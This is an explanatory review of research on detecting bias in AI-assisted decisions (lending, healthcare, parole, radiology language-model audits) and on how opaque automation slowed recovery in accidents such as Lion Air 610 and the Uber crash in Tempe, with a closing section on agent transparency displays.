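Demographic parity can be a poor guide when the groups differ in how many people qualify. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, point out that a system could then achieve parity by accepting unqualified people from the disadvantaged group. Another measure, equality of opportunity, requires the system to accept the same share of qualified people from each group.

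The same decisions can satisfy equality of opportunity but not demographic parity. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan, and a perfect model approves exactly those 100 people. It accepts every qualified applicant, so it satisfies equality of opportunity. But its demographic parity is 0.67, so it fails the four-fifths rule. Whether this is fair depends partly on why fewer women would repay. For instance, they might have been paying higher interest than men for the same loans.

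Equality of opportunity is also harder to measure, because a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Goyal and colleagues add that a system can't always satisfy every definition of fairness at once. An employee told to "watch for bias" without a definition of it doesn't know which gap to look for.

### Bias in what the system predicts

Even a user who understood every input would miss some biases. The best-known example is from Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

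Cost is a misleading measure of need when some people have less access to care. The American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% of everyone selected.

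A nurse looking at one patient's score could hardly have noticed the bias. A faithful explanation would have listed inputs such as earlier treatments and costs, all of which seem relevant to a patient's health. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem either, because the algorithm predicted costs well. Researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health within each racial group.

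In that case, cost stood in for what the health systems wanted to predict. More often, the stand-in is a proxy feature, such as postcode for race or length of credit history for age. Users can recognise a proxy only if they know about the correlation, and some proxies aren't visible at all.

An experiment shows how much information a model can get from parts of a medical image where a user wouldn't look. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five conditions on chest X-rays after blacking out a rectangle around the lungs. Each score is the probability that a network rates a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The networks scored between 0.85 and 0.93 for fluid around the lungs. Their lowest score was 0.74, for pneumonia.

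Networks trained on complete images did better when the experimenters removed the lungs than when they removed everything else. Some of this may be legitimate, since signs of certain conditions can extend beyond the lungs. But Sourget and colleagues concluded that the networks were probably using shortcuts, features that happen to accompany a disease in the training data. They also found that a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray direction scored between 0.60 and 0.77. The study did not test whether the shortcuts disadvantaged any group of patients, but if they did, a radiologist looking at the lungs would have no reason to suspect it.

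### Do explanations protect clinicians from a biased model?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether 457 clinicians would notice when a model's reasons made no medical sense. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray when the model was biased.

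Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations may have helped a little, but most of the loss of accuracy remained even though the heat maps highlighted the wrong places.

Each clinician saw only three predictions from a biased model, far too few to reveal a pattern across patients. They could still have rejected each prediction individually, but a heat map doesn't show how the model used the highlighted area. A clinician who saw a highlighted bone would have had to infer that the model was estimating the patient's age, and then that it was using age in place of signs of disease.

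### Gender and university in a lending model

Goyal and colleagues gave their participants much clearer explanations. They used real loans from the lending website Prosper, but assigned each applicant a fictitious gender or university. In the altered data, 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. The universities included women's colleges, so a model without the applicant's gender could still learn to disadvantage women by using their university.

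The 350 participants judged whether applicants would repay on time or late. Each saw the model's prediction and either the applicants' gender or their university. Some also saw a faithful bar chart of how much each input raised or lowered the model's score.

After participants had judged ten applicants, the experimenters told them that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men and had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who had seen applicants' universities also received a chart showing how strongly each university was associated with women or men. All participants then judged ten more applicants. The table shows how the ratio of women's to men's approval rates changed in participants' own decisions. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

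| What changed | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations added, nothing disclosed | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Bias and proxy disclosed, no explanations | – | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Bias and proxy disclosed to people with explanations | – | +0.16* |

Explanations helped participants notice the direct bias but not the indirect one. When the chart showed a bar for gender, participants rated the model's fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale than participants without explanations. When it showed a bar for university, their ratings did not change significantly. Yet in both cases, participants who saw explanations approved fewer women, which made decisions less equal. Those who saw the gender bar followed the model more closely even though they knew something was wrong.

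The participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Without explanations, people judged the universities for themselves, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". With explanations, some adopted the model's rating and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The chart had given them a reason to reject her that seemed to be about merit. Many of those whose chart showed gender wrote that they were trying to ignore it. They could have done this by leaving out the gender bar and checking whether the remaining bars favoured approval. But some agreed with a refusal because the negative bars outweighed the positive ones, even though the positive bars would have outweighed the negative ones without gender.

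Explanations also raised participants' accuracy, but this is weak evidence that they help. Goyal and colleagues had to estimate the right answers from the altered data, in which women repaid less often, so a participant who marked women down because of their gender would on average score higher. Similarly, if a bank tested its staff against records from a discriminatory past, their measured accuracy would rise as their decisions became more biased.

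### Does it help to tell users about the bias?

Among participants who saw universities and explanations, the ratio of women's to men's approval rates rose by 0.10 when they learned about the bias and by 0.16 when they also learned which universities were associated with women. The ratio rose because they approved more women, while approvals of men hardly changed. Disclosing the bias without explanations did not significantly change the ratio, even where it made people rate the model as less fair. A likely reason is that they knew women were at a disadvantage but couldn't tell which refusals were due to the bias.

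This success is smaller than it seems because, in this experiment, disclosure mainly reversed a drop in the ratio that the explanations had caused. People who received both explanations and disclosure did not make significantly more equal decisions than people who received neither. The difference was 0.01 for gender and 0.03 for university with full disclosure. All participants received the disclosure between the first and second round, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

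Disclosure did not persuade everyone. One participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others couldn't remember which universities were women's colleges, a problem that a clearer screen could easily fix. People who trusted AI in general were less likely to notice the indirect bias, and their decisions tended to be less equal before the disclosure.

Before disclosure can help, someone must have measured the bias and identified the proxy, and a developer who knows that much might do better to correct the model. Goyal and colleagues reply that an organisation often can't correct the model, for example because it only has access to the outputs through another company's service. Disclosure is most useful to such an organisation, provided it can obtain or carry out the measurement.

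### Overrides prompted by a suspicious word

An explanation that shows a protected feature can also lead people to reject the system's output. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022; final version 2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested whether this makes people's decisions fairer. The 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography and got six wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

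Schoeffer and colleagues built two models that gave identical recommendations for these biographies. One relied on job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns. One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, a second saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no explanation.

Participants who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among those who saw job-related words. They also overrode it more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to Gallaga's article *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the University of Texas's business school. But they were no better at choosing when to override it. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could easily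 be due to chance.

The gap in errors between women and men nevertheless shrank. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the men. With gendered words highlighted, this gap fell from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because participants mistook fewer women and more men for teachers. For example, if the number of these errors per 100 professors of each sex fell from 41 to 36 for women and rose from 22 to 26 for men, the gap would almost halve, but the total would fall only from 63 to 62.

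Spreading the same number of errors more evenly may be worthwhile, especially if one group has borne most of them. But participants reacted to the highlighted words and could not tell which recommendations were wrong. They narrowed the gap because Schoeffer and colleagues chose cases where the AI's errors followed the stereotype people expected. If a model used the same gendered words but underrated men, people who corrected in the usual direction would widen the gap.

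The participants who saw job-related words received the same biased recommendations with an explanation that looked harmless. The gaps between men and women grew larger in this group than with no explanation. A list of inputs without protected features reassured people about a model whose errors were just as one-sided, and a dishonest developer could exploit this. Leaving out protected features is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and Schoeffer and colleagues cite cases in which including them improved outcomes for Black people or women.

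People's own views also affect what they find suspicious. According to *Explaining Models* (2019), by Dodge, Liao and colleagues, explanations of how much a decision depended on a particular feature exposed that feature's unequal effects most effectively, but only to people who already considered its use unfair. Two reviewers with different opinions about the use of race may therefore disagree about whether the same explanation reveals a problem.

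### Users can learn the bias

People who work with a biased model may carry its bias into their own judgement. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which explanations led participants to make more unfair decisions. The effect persisted after the experimenters removed the model's predictions and explanations. Similarly, participants in von Felten and colleagues' diagnosis experiment came to choose dengue more often before seeing any advice.

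This weakens a common safeguard, in which a person decides first and then compares their answer with the system's. After months of using the system, the person may give the same answer because they share its bias. An organisation that wants to know what its staff would decide without the system should record their decisions before introducing it, because switching it off later may not restore their earlier judgement.

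These were short experiments, mostly with members of the public, and they do not show how long the effect lasts. Experienced staff may resist the effect better because they have seen more cases, or they may be more susceptible because they see so many of the system's outputs.

### A display of bias for parole decisions

The explanations in the lending and biography experiments showed how a model had reached a decision, but users had to work out for themselves whether the model was biased. Daish and colleagues designed a chart that shows the bias directly. A vertical line shows how strongly the AI as a whole favours one ethnic group, and bars show how much each input contributes to that bias.

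A real system could produce such a chart by measuring a gap between groups, shuffling the values of one input among the cases, and measuring the gap again. If shuffling the number of earlier offences reduced a 15-point gap to 4 points (invented figures), that input would account for 11 points of the gap. The method needs a large set of cases with known outcomes and group membership.

Daish and colleagues tested the chart with 48 Americans who used altered court records from Florida to decide whether to grant candidates parole. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both the recommendations and the chart, in varying order. For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between male and female candidates and between Black and white candidates. Because these gaps were smallest with the chart, the researchers concluded that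 it made decisions fairer.

The measurement method casts doubt on this conclusion. Participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI, and 32 with the AI and the chart. The 8 cases decided alone included only four per group, so one extra mistake changes a group's accuracy by 25 points, and even someone who treats both groups alike will usually show a gap. The last column of the table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce in such people if they were right 60% of the time, as these participants were.

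| Condition | Cases | Gap by sex (points) | Gap by race (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| With AI | 16 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 13.7 |

All the reported gaps are close to or below what chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation they ran before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of cases, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The study would need to give participants the same number of cases in each condition to show that the chart made them fairer.

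The AI in the experiment also had no bias to correct. Daish and colleagues balanced its recommendations across sex, race and actual reoffending, which made half of them wrong, and they generated the charts with random numbers. Participants warned of strong bias against Black candidates saw recommendations that treated Black and white candidates alike. This gave the experimenters close control over what participants saw, but the study can't show whether people would use a true warning to correct a biased model.

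The study reports one improvement. The share of refused parole candidates who reoffended rose from 45% when participants worked alone to 63% with the chart. Overall accuracy, however, stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. Since half of all candidates reoffended, 60% accuracy means that the share of reoffenders among refused candidates must be above 50% when all participants' decisions are pooled. The 45% probably reflects averaging over participants, some of whom refused very few candidates.

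Participants found the system harder to use with the chart, and its score on a standard usability questionnaire fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Even after watching an introductory video, they identified the amount of bias correctly only 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time. Future displays will probably need to be simpler.

### What a user can detect and what requires an audit

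An individual user can detect some kinds of bias. If a faithful explanation shows that gender lowered an applicant's score, the user can object without statistics. A user can also correct a single decision by checking it against better evidence, such as a payslip that contradicts the system's estimate of income. An extreme gap can be obvious after a few cases. If a model approves five men in a row and refuses five women, a fair model with a 50% approval rate would produce that result only once in 1,024 times.

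A user with access to the system can also change an applicant's gender and run the case again. If the answer changes, the system used gender, though with a language model the user should repeat the test several times because its answers vary from run to run. If the answer stays the same, the system may still be using a proxy for gender, such as the applicant's university or occupation, which the test leaves unchanged.

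Finding gaps in approval or error rates between groups requires an audit that combines cases from many users. The auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, and organisations often don't record this. American law forbids lenders to consider gender, so the loan data Goyal and colleagues used did not include it, and they had to invent the applicants' gender. The auditor also needs a measure of the outcome that does not share the system's bias. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, compared cost predictions with patients' health.

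An audit should cover the final human decisions as well as the system's outputs, because the decisions can be more or less biased than the outputs. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, people working with the AI made more equal decisions than the AI alone in every condition. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, the type of explanation changed the gap between men and women in the final decisions, but the system's recommendations stayed the same, so an audit of the recommendations alone would have missed the change.

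Audits of language models can be large. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) wrote eight versions of each of 286 published radiology cases, changing only the patient's race and sex. They gave every version to three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), with and without images and with three kinds of instructions. They repeated each run three times, which produced 123,552 answers to evaluate.

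Within each combination of model, input and instructions, accuracy for patients of the same sex differed by at most 3.5 percentage points between racial groups. A hospital comparing different patients would need about 2,500 from each group to detect a difference of that size. Using the same cases and changing only the patient's race and sex makes the comparison more sensitive.

Horiuchi and colleagues concluded that the models were biased, citing ten significant differences by race and four by sex. But they made 216 comparisons by race and, judging by the design, 72 by sex, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons because they considered the study exploratory. At the 5% level, about eleven of the comparisons by race and four of those by sex would be significant by chance if the models had no bias. Researchers would have to test those fourteen comparisons again on new cases to find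 out whether any of the differences is real.

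## Why does opacity make recovery from a critical failure harder?

An organisation can take months to find bias, which shows up only when someone compares many cases, but a supervisor has only minutes or seconds to diagnose a breakdown and respond. The supervisor has to remember, guess or look around for any information the system doesn't show, which slows recovery. How much this matters depends on which fact is missing and how much time there is.

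### Four stages and one clock

Recovering from a failure involves noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing what it is, deciding what to do, and acting. It succeeds if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available.

The time available for recovery runs from the start of the failure to the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. A late alarm therefore leaves the supervisor less time to act.

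Suppose a driver needs six seconds (an invented figure) to take over from an automated car travelling at 100 km/h. The car covers about 28 metres every second.

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the alarm and looks up | 1.0 s | 28 m |
| Works out what is wrong | 2.5 s | 69 m |
| Chooses between braking and steering | 1.0 s | 28 m |
| Gets into position and starts to brake | 1.5 s | 42 m |
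| Total | 6.0 s | 167 m |

Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, adds another 55 metres. If the alarm sounds when a stationary lorry is 200 metres ahead, the car will hit it at about 63 km/h. If the driver already knew what was wrong and needed only half a second to confirm it, the takeover would last four seconds and the car would stop 34 metres short.

People can sometimes respond to a failure without diagnosing it, but diagnosis matters most when no single action is safe in every case. A driver who brakes whenever the alarm sounds doesn't need to know the reason, and on an empty road this is a good response. Braking is a worse response when a lorry is close behind, and a pilot can't stop in flight.

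Diagnosing the failure can also be by far the longest step in recovery. Endsley's *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew wanted to fly towards a beacon called Rozo, marked R on their map, so they entered "R" into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R meant a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The highly experienced crew took more than a minute to notice and then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They turned back towards the correct course but kept descending, and the screen that clearly showed their route did not show the height of the ground.

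The computer at Cali carried out the crew's instructions, so the accident began with a human error and an inconsistent naming scheme. Opacity became a problem afterwards, when the crew could not easily find out where the aircraft was going and why.

In another accident on Endsley's slides, recovery never began. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off from Detroit because its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift, were in the wrong position. The crew didn't know this, or that the automatic system that should have warned them had failed. Four years earlier, Bainbridge had asked who would notice when an alarm was broken.

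### Awareness declines while the automation works

Some of the delay in responding to an emergency comes from what operators were doing before it began. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris published an experiment in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People's loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

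People who only monitor an automated system may see everything they need to see without fully understanding it. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) uses Merat and colleagues' classification, in which drivers are in the loop if they steer and monitor, on the loop if they only monitor, and out of the loop if they do neither. Citing Endsley and Kiris, the paper argues that drivers on the loop remain aware of simple facts but understand less of what the changes around them mean. Such a driver might see brake lights ahead without realising that her own car isn't slowing down. She would notice the problem quickly but lose time working out what was wrong.

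If passivity is the cause, better information can solve only part of the problem. Researchers have therefore tested intermediate levels of automation that leave the operator some of the work, as in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Endsley's slides report results for ten levels between manual control and full automation. People recovered most slowly when they could queue a long series of tasks for the machine in advance, which left them furthest out of the loop.

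*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* noted in 2012 that only a few studies had systematically examined how the degree of automation affects people, and that their results were somewhat mixed. An organisation therefore can't assume that automating a little less will help an operator recover faster.

The problem persists with newer technology. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes it in cars with Level 3 automation, which drive themselves under certain conditions but require the driver to take over on request. Drivers often do something else in the meantime, and they respond more slowly and less effectively when the request comes. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) lists finding the source of a failure and choosing the right action among the difficulties that follow it. These are the second and third stages of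 recovery.

### A heartbeat on the dashboard

*Automation Transparency* (2019), by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, examines whether a display can keep drivers prepared for a takeover. In a driving simulator, an automated car took 34 people along a British motorway at 70 mph while they worked on a visual search task on a tablet. The car passed through fog of varying density. Fog interferes with the sensors of automated cars, so the system became less reliable as visibility fell.

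One group of drivers could see this through an animated heart on the dashboard, which beat 50 times a minute in clear weather and 140 times in the thickest fog. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up. The other group had no such display. After about 20 minutes, in thick fog, the car sounded an alarm and prompted the driver to take over. A stationary vehicle was seven seconds ahead (about 219 metres), and another car was overtaking on the right.

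| Average after the alarm | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first use of steering or pedals | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

The smallest time to collision measures how close the driver came to hitting something, in seconds left before impact at the current speed. It was 1.1 seconds longer for drivers with the display, or about 35 metres at 70 mph, and they swerved less sharply. But they did not touch the controls significantly sooner. The alarm was loud and clear enough to make both groups act, so the display probably helped drivers afterwards, when they had to understand the traffic and choose a manoeuvre.

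The drivers' behaviour before the alarm supports this. When the fog thickened, those with the display shifted about 22% of their viewing time from the search task to the road and instruments. They also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the experimenters froze the simulation. Drivers without the display could see the same fog through the windscreen, but it didn't change their trust in the car or how much they watched the road.

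The experiment's timing favored the display. The failure came when the heart was beating fastest, so drivers who believed the display were already looking in the right place. A real system can also fail while it is registering low uncertainty, and a driver who has learned to relax when the heart beats slowly may then be worse prepared than one with no display. Kunze and colleagues did not test this case, nor did they test a plain reminder to watch the road, which might have worked as well as a measure of uncertainty.

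The display had drawbacks. Drivers spent 12% of their time looking at it, reported significantly more effort, and completed less of the search task even in clear weather. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking it for long in a car that almost never fails.

A more recent experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) tested separately the effects of making an automated decision aid more transparent and of showing its confidence. Greater transparency led to more accurate use and faster correct decisions. Showing confidence had no net effect. When confidence was low, people rejected more of the aid's wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and they took longer. This is consistent with the simulator result, because the drivers only had to decide where to look, not whether to accept advice, and looking at the road is seldom a mistake.

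### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had given the aircraft an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Code7700, a website for pilots, describes MCAS as an electronic fix that makes the aircraft behave like earlier 737s when it approaches a stall.

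MCAS relied on a single sensor. On this flight the sensor gave wrong readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, the head of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee said that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had mentioned MCAS. He also called its design and certification inadequate.

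The pilots could easily tell that something was wrong. Slides on the investigation published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research organisation, show that the aircraft's measurements of its angle to the air already disagreed by 21 degrees as it accelerated along the runway. As soon as the nose wheel left the ground, the control column began to shake to warn of a stall. Flags for unreliable speed and altitude appeared on the pilots' screens. The crew had to work out what connected these simultaneous alarms while a function they had never heard of was moving the stabiliser.

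The crew had about 13 minutes, over a hundred times longer than was available in the Tempe accident described below. The extra time did not help enough, because the existence of MCAS was not shown on any screen or in the manual. They could still have stopped it by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, which pilots learn to do when the stabiliser moves by itself. But pilots have to recognise the situation first, and that is harder when they are also dealing with a stall warning and two instrument warnings, and nobody has told them that the aircraft can move the stabiliser in this way.

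Ignorance of MCAS was one cause among many, and the committee listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the committee concluded that Boeing set the events in motion but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) names some of these factors: maintenance staff had not discovered that the sensor was miscalibrated, nobody had properly documented faults on earlier flights, and the crew worked together poorly. The Los Angeles Times (2019) emphasises training, because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if MCAS malfunctioned.

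Several of these causes would have remained if Boeing had described MCAS in the manual. Comparing readings from a second sensor might have stopped MCAS from acting at all, leaving the pilots with much less to recover from. Written disclosure also has limits, since a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin about the fault. But the Indonesian investigation gives unusually direct evidence that missing information contributed to a disaster, because the investigators themselves named the gap in the manual and training as a contributing factor.

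### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table combines the report's timeline with details from *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

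| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| Next few seconds | Changes the label several times, including to "unknown object" and "bicyclist" | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Plans to steer around what it treats as a stationary object | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Calculates that a collision is imminent and begins to slow down gently | Looking down |
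| About 1 s | | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Alerts the operator | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | | Starts to steer left |

The software detected the pedestrian in good time but never predicted where she was going. According to *Blind Spot*, it restarted tracking each time it changed her label, so it lost the earlier positions that would have shown her moving into the car's path.

None of this reached the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about three and a half metres away. If an alarm had sounded 5.6 seconds before impact and she had reacted within 2.4 seconds, like the drivers without a display in Kunze and colleagues' simulator, she would have had more than 50 metres left. A car travelling at 45 mph can stop in about 30 metres.

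But the software could not have warned of a collision at that point, because it had not predicted one. It could have reported only that its classification was uncertain. Whether this would make a useful alarm depends on how often labels change when nothing is wrong. If they change every few minutes, operators would soon learn to ignore the alarm, as people do with other alarms that are mostly false.

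The design also required the operator to do something nobody could have done. Once a collision was unavoidable, the software relied on her to intervene within 1.2 seconds instead of braking hard to make the crash less severe. By a rough calculation, automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, starting 0.2 seconds into that interval, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 19 mph.

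The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the automation because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, which means that she could have responded to what she saw through the windscreen without knowing anything about the labels. Her knowledge of how the system worked was not a factor either.

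Yet the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for not guarding against it. Uber could have checked recordings of its operators but rarely did. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that a tablet had made the automation easier to monitor, but that removing the second person made the remaining operator's job more demanding. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

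Opacity therefore explains less of the Tempe accident than of the Lion Air one. The operator wasn't looking at the screen and would have missed a message on it, but might have noticed a sound. Better software would have helped more than either kind of alert. Uber told the NTSB that a later version would have recognised the pedestrian and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. Uber was assessing its own product, but if it was right, the operator would not have had to take over.

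### Undisclosed functions, undisplayed states and unintelligible reasoning

The two accidents involved different kinds of opacity, which need different remedies.

| Kind of opacity | What the operator cannot find out | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed function | That the system can do a certain thing at all | MCAS moved the stabiliser | Manuals and training |
| Undisplayed state | What the system is doing or detecting now | The label for the pedestrian kept changing | Displays and alarms |
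| Unintelligible reasoning | Why the system produced a particular output | The software took a pedestrian for a vehicle | Readable models or faithful explanations, where they exist |

Not telling people about a function mainly delays diagnosis, because they seldom think of a cause they have never heard of. If the system doesn't show its current state, they may not notice the failure at all. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) describes some cars of the time in which a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey, sometimes without any sound, when the lane-keeping system could no longer detect the road markings. Drivers tend to assume that a system that is on is working and will warn them if it stops. A driver who is properly watching the road will miss the grey symbol and may notice the problem only when the car drifts.

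Unintelligible reasoning is the only form of opacity specific to machine learning. Conventional programs can be hard to follow, but an engineer with enough time can trace which rule produced an action. *Human control of AI systems* cites two disasters with conventional automation, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, the operators could not work out the cause of the failure or resolve it. MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, also followed fixed rules, which Boeing could have explained to pilots in a paragraph.

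Even in the Tempe crash, investigators could explain most of what happened without interpreting a learned model. They knew what sequence of labels the software had assigned, that it had not predicted the pedestrian's path, and that it had a rule against emergency braking. Uber's engineers could have known all of this beforehand. These facts did not explain why the software had labelled a pedestrian as a vehicle. Heat maps and similar methods are meant to answer such questions. A good answer might have helped the engineers correct the software before the crash, but the operator could not have used it in 5.6 seconds.

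Manufacturers can therefore remove much of the opacity that hinders recovery by describing what they built and showing what it is doing, without any progress in explaining neural networks. This is not always possible with learned systems, because developers can list the functions they wrote but not every behavior a model picked up from its data. Like the Lion Air crew, an operator may then face a machine doing something that no manual mentions, but in this case the manufacturer doesn't know about it either.

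### Is there time for an explanation?

One objection to relying on explanations is that nobody can read one in a fast emergency. At 240 words a minute, a person with 5.6 seconds to respond would use all of that time reading about 22 words. Carsten and Martens want car interfaces that let drivers take over by skill or, where necessary, by a simple rule, because working a problem out from general knowledge is slower and less effective.

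Explanations help before a failure by improving the user's mental model, a view in line with that of the National Academies committee. A pilot who learned in training that a faulty sensor can make the stabiliser push the nose down can quickly recognise the cause when it happens. An explanation after a near miss can prepare the user for the next emergency in the same way.

The reply is convincing for failures that somebody has foreseen or experienced, but weaker for new ones. Knowing about a weakness in advance also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. Kunze and colleagues told all their participants that automated driving can fail and let them practise emergency manoeuvres for at least half an hour. When the fog came, only those with the display paid more attention to the road. A general warning is less informative than an explanation of when and why a system fails, so the experiment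 doesn't refute the reply, but it suggests that people also need a reminder at the right moment.

Emergencies can also last longer than the few seconds assumed in the objection. The crews at Cali and Jakarta had minutes, and they could have read a five- or six-word message identifying the beacon the aircraft was heading for, or the function moving the stabiliser, in about two seconds. A short explanation can therefore be worth displaying even in an emergency if diagnosis is causing the delay. In the last 1.2 seconds at Tempe, no display or training could have made a difference, and only automatic braking could still have reduced the force of the impact.

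## What should the operator see while the system is running?

The crews at Cali and Jakarta had time to read a message of five or six words, but a designer would have had to choose the words beforehand. A screen that displays all of a system's information takes too long to read. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a way to choose what to show, and many later experiments have followed it. They wrote the paper for the US Army Research Laboratory and had in mind soldiers who supervise robots, but the method applies to any machine that pursues a goal under human supervision.

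### Three levels of information

The model applies the three parts of Endsley's definition of situation awareness to the machine. Level 1 covers the machine's goals, current state and planned actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers its predictions of what will happen and how likely its plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

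In this invented example, a cargo ship has an automatic collision-avoidance system. A ferry is approaching from the right, at right angles to the ship's course, and both vessels are travelling at 12 knots. An officer might see the following on one screen, with distances in nautical miles.

| Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1: Goal and action | Avoiding the ferry by turning 40° to the right, then returning to course |
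| 2: Reasoning | Ferry 3.4 miles away, crossing from the right. Collision in 12 minutes on present courses. This ship must give way |
| 3: Outcome and uncertainty | Will pass 1.2 miles behind the ferry in 9 minutes. If the ferry slows to 6 knots, 0.7 miles |

The officer can see from the level 1 line that the turn is deliberate and not a steering fault. She can use the level 2 line to check the system's reasons against what she knows, such as the ferry's radio message that it is stopping. The level 3 line lets her decide now whether 0.7 miles would be enough.

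Each stage in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat the levels as separate kinds of information that a designer can combine. They suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the action and its expected outcome. Three years later, nobody had tested this suggestion, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department.

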